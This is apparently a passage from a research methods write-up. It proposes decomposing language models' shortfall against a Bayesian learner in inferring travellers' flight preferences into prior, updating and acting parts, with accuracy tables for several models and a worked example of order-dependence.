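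4. After every choice, ask the model what the user wants and which new flights it recommends. Ask in a separate branch of the conversation, as Qiu and colleagues do, so that the questions cannot affect later rounds. Rotate the answers through every position, as Samanta and colleagues do, to cancel a preference for the first option.
5. Have a program recommend flights from the model's stated beliefs.
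6. Repeat everything with reversed labels.

This gives four accuracies after each round. Call them A for the Bayesian learner with the right prior, B for the one with the elicited prior, C for the program that uses the model's stated beliefs, and D for the model itself. The shortfall then splits into three parts:

A − D = (A − B) + (B − C) + (C − D)

The prior accounts for the first part, updating for the second and acting for the third. Qiu and colleagues' results after five rounds already provide everything except B.

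| Model | A | C | D | Prior and updating together (A − C) | Acting (C − D) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 81% | 57% | 51% | 24 | 6 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 81% | 50% | 42% | 31 | 8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 81% | 48% | 37% | 33 | 11 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 81% | 47% | 38% | 34 | 9 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 81% | 34% | 37% | 47 | −3 |

If a Bayesian learner with Gemma's elicited prior reached 70%, for example, the prior would account for 11 of Gemma's 33 points and updating for 22. These parts need not correspond to separate steps inside a model, as Qwen's negative figure shows. Qwen's recommendations were slightly better than its stated beliefs allow, so they cannot have come from those beliefs.

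The split also depends on which component one corrects first. The table shows the share of time-minded travellers that each of four learners identifies after five choices.

| | Starts at even odds | Starts at 1 to 99 |
|---|---|---|
| Uses all the evidence | 94.2% | 32.8% |
| Uses a quarter of the evidence | 94.2% | 0% |

The protocol compares the bottom-right learner with the top-left one by way of the top right, which attributes 61.4 points to the prior and 32.8 to updating. Going by way of the bottom left would attribute all 94.2 points to the prior, because a learner that starts at even odds names the same type however weakly it updates. Its weak updating affects only log-loss, which rises from 0.16 to 0.34. Researchers should therefore report both scores and, where possible, also test the other order by giving the language model a better prior, either through the prompt or by patching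 a belief into its activations.

An inaccurate elicited prior would distort B and move points between the first two parts. For example, multiplying separate answers for each feature leaves out correlations that the model's prior may include. The recommendations from step 2 offer a partial check. If they differ from those of a Bayesian learner with the elicited prior, the model either acts on a different prior or has trouble applying the elicited one. Giving the model an explicit description of a user's preferences and asking it to pick flights would help distinguish these explanations.
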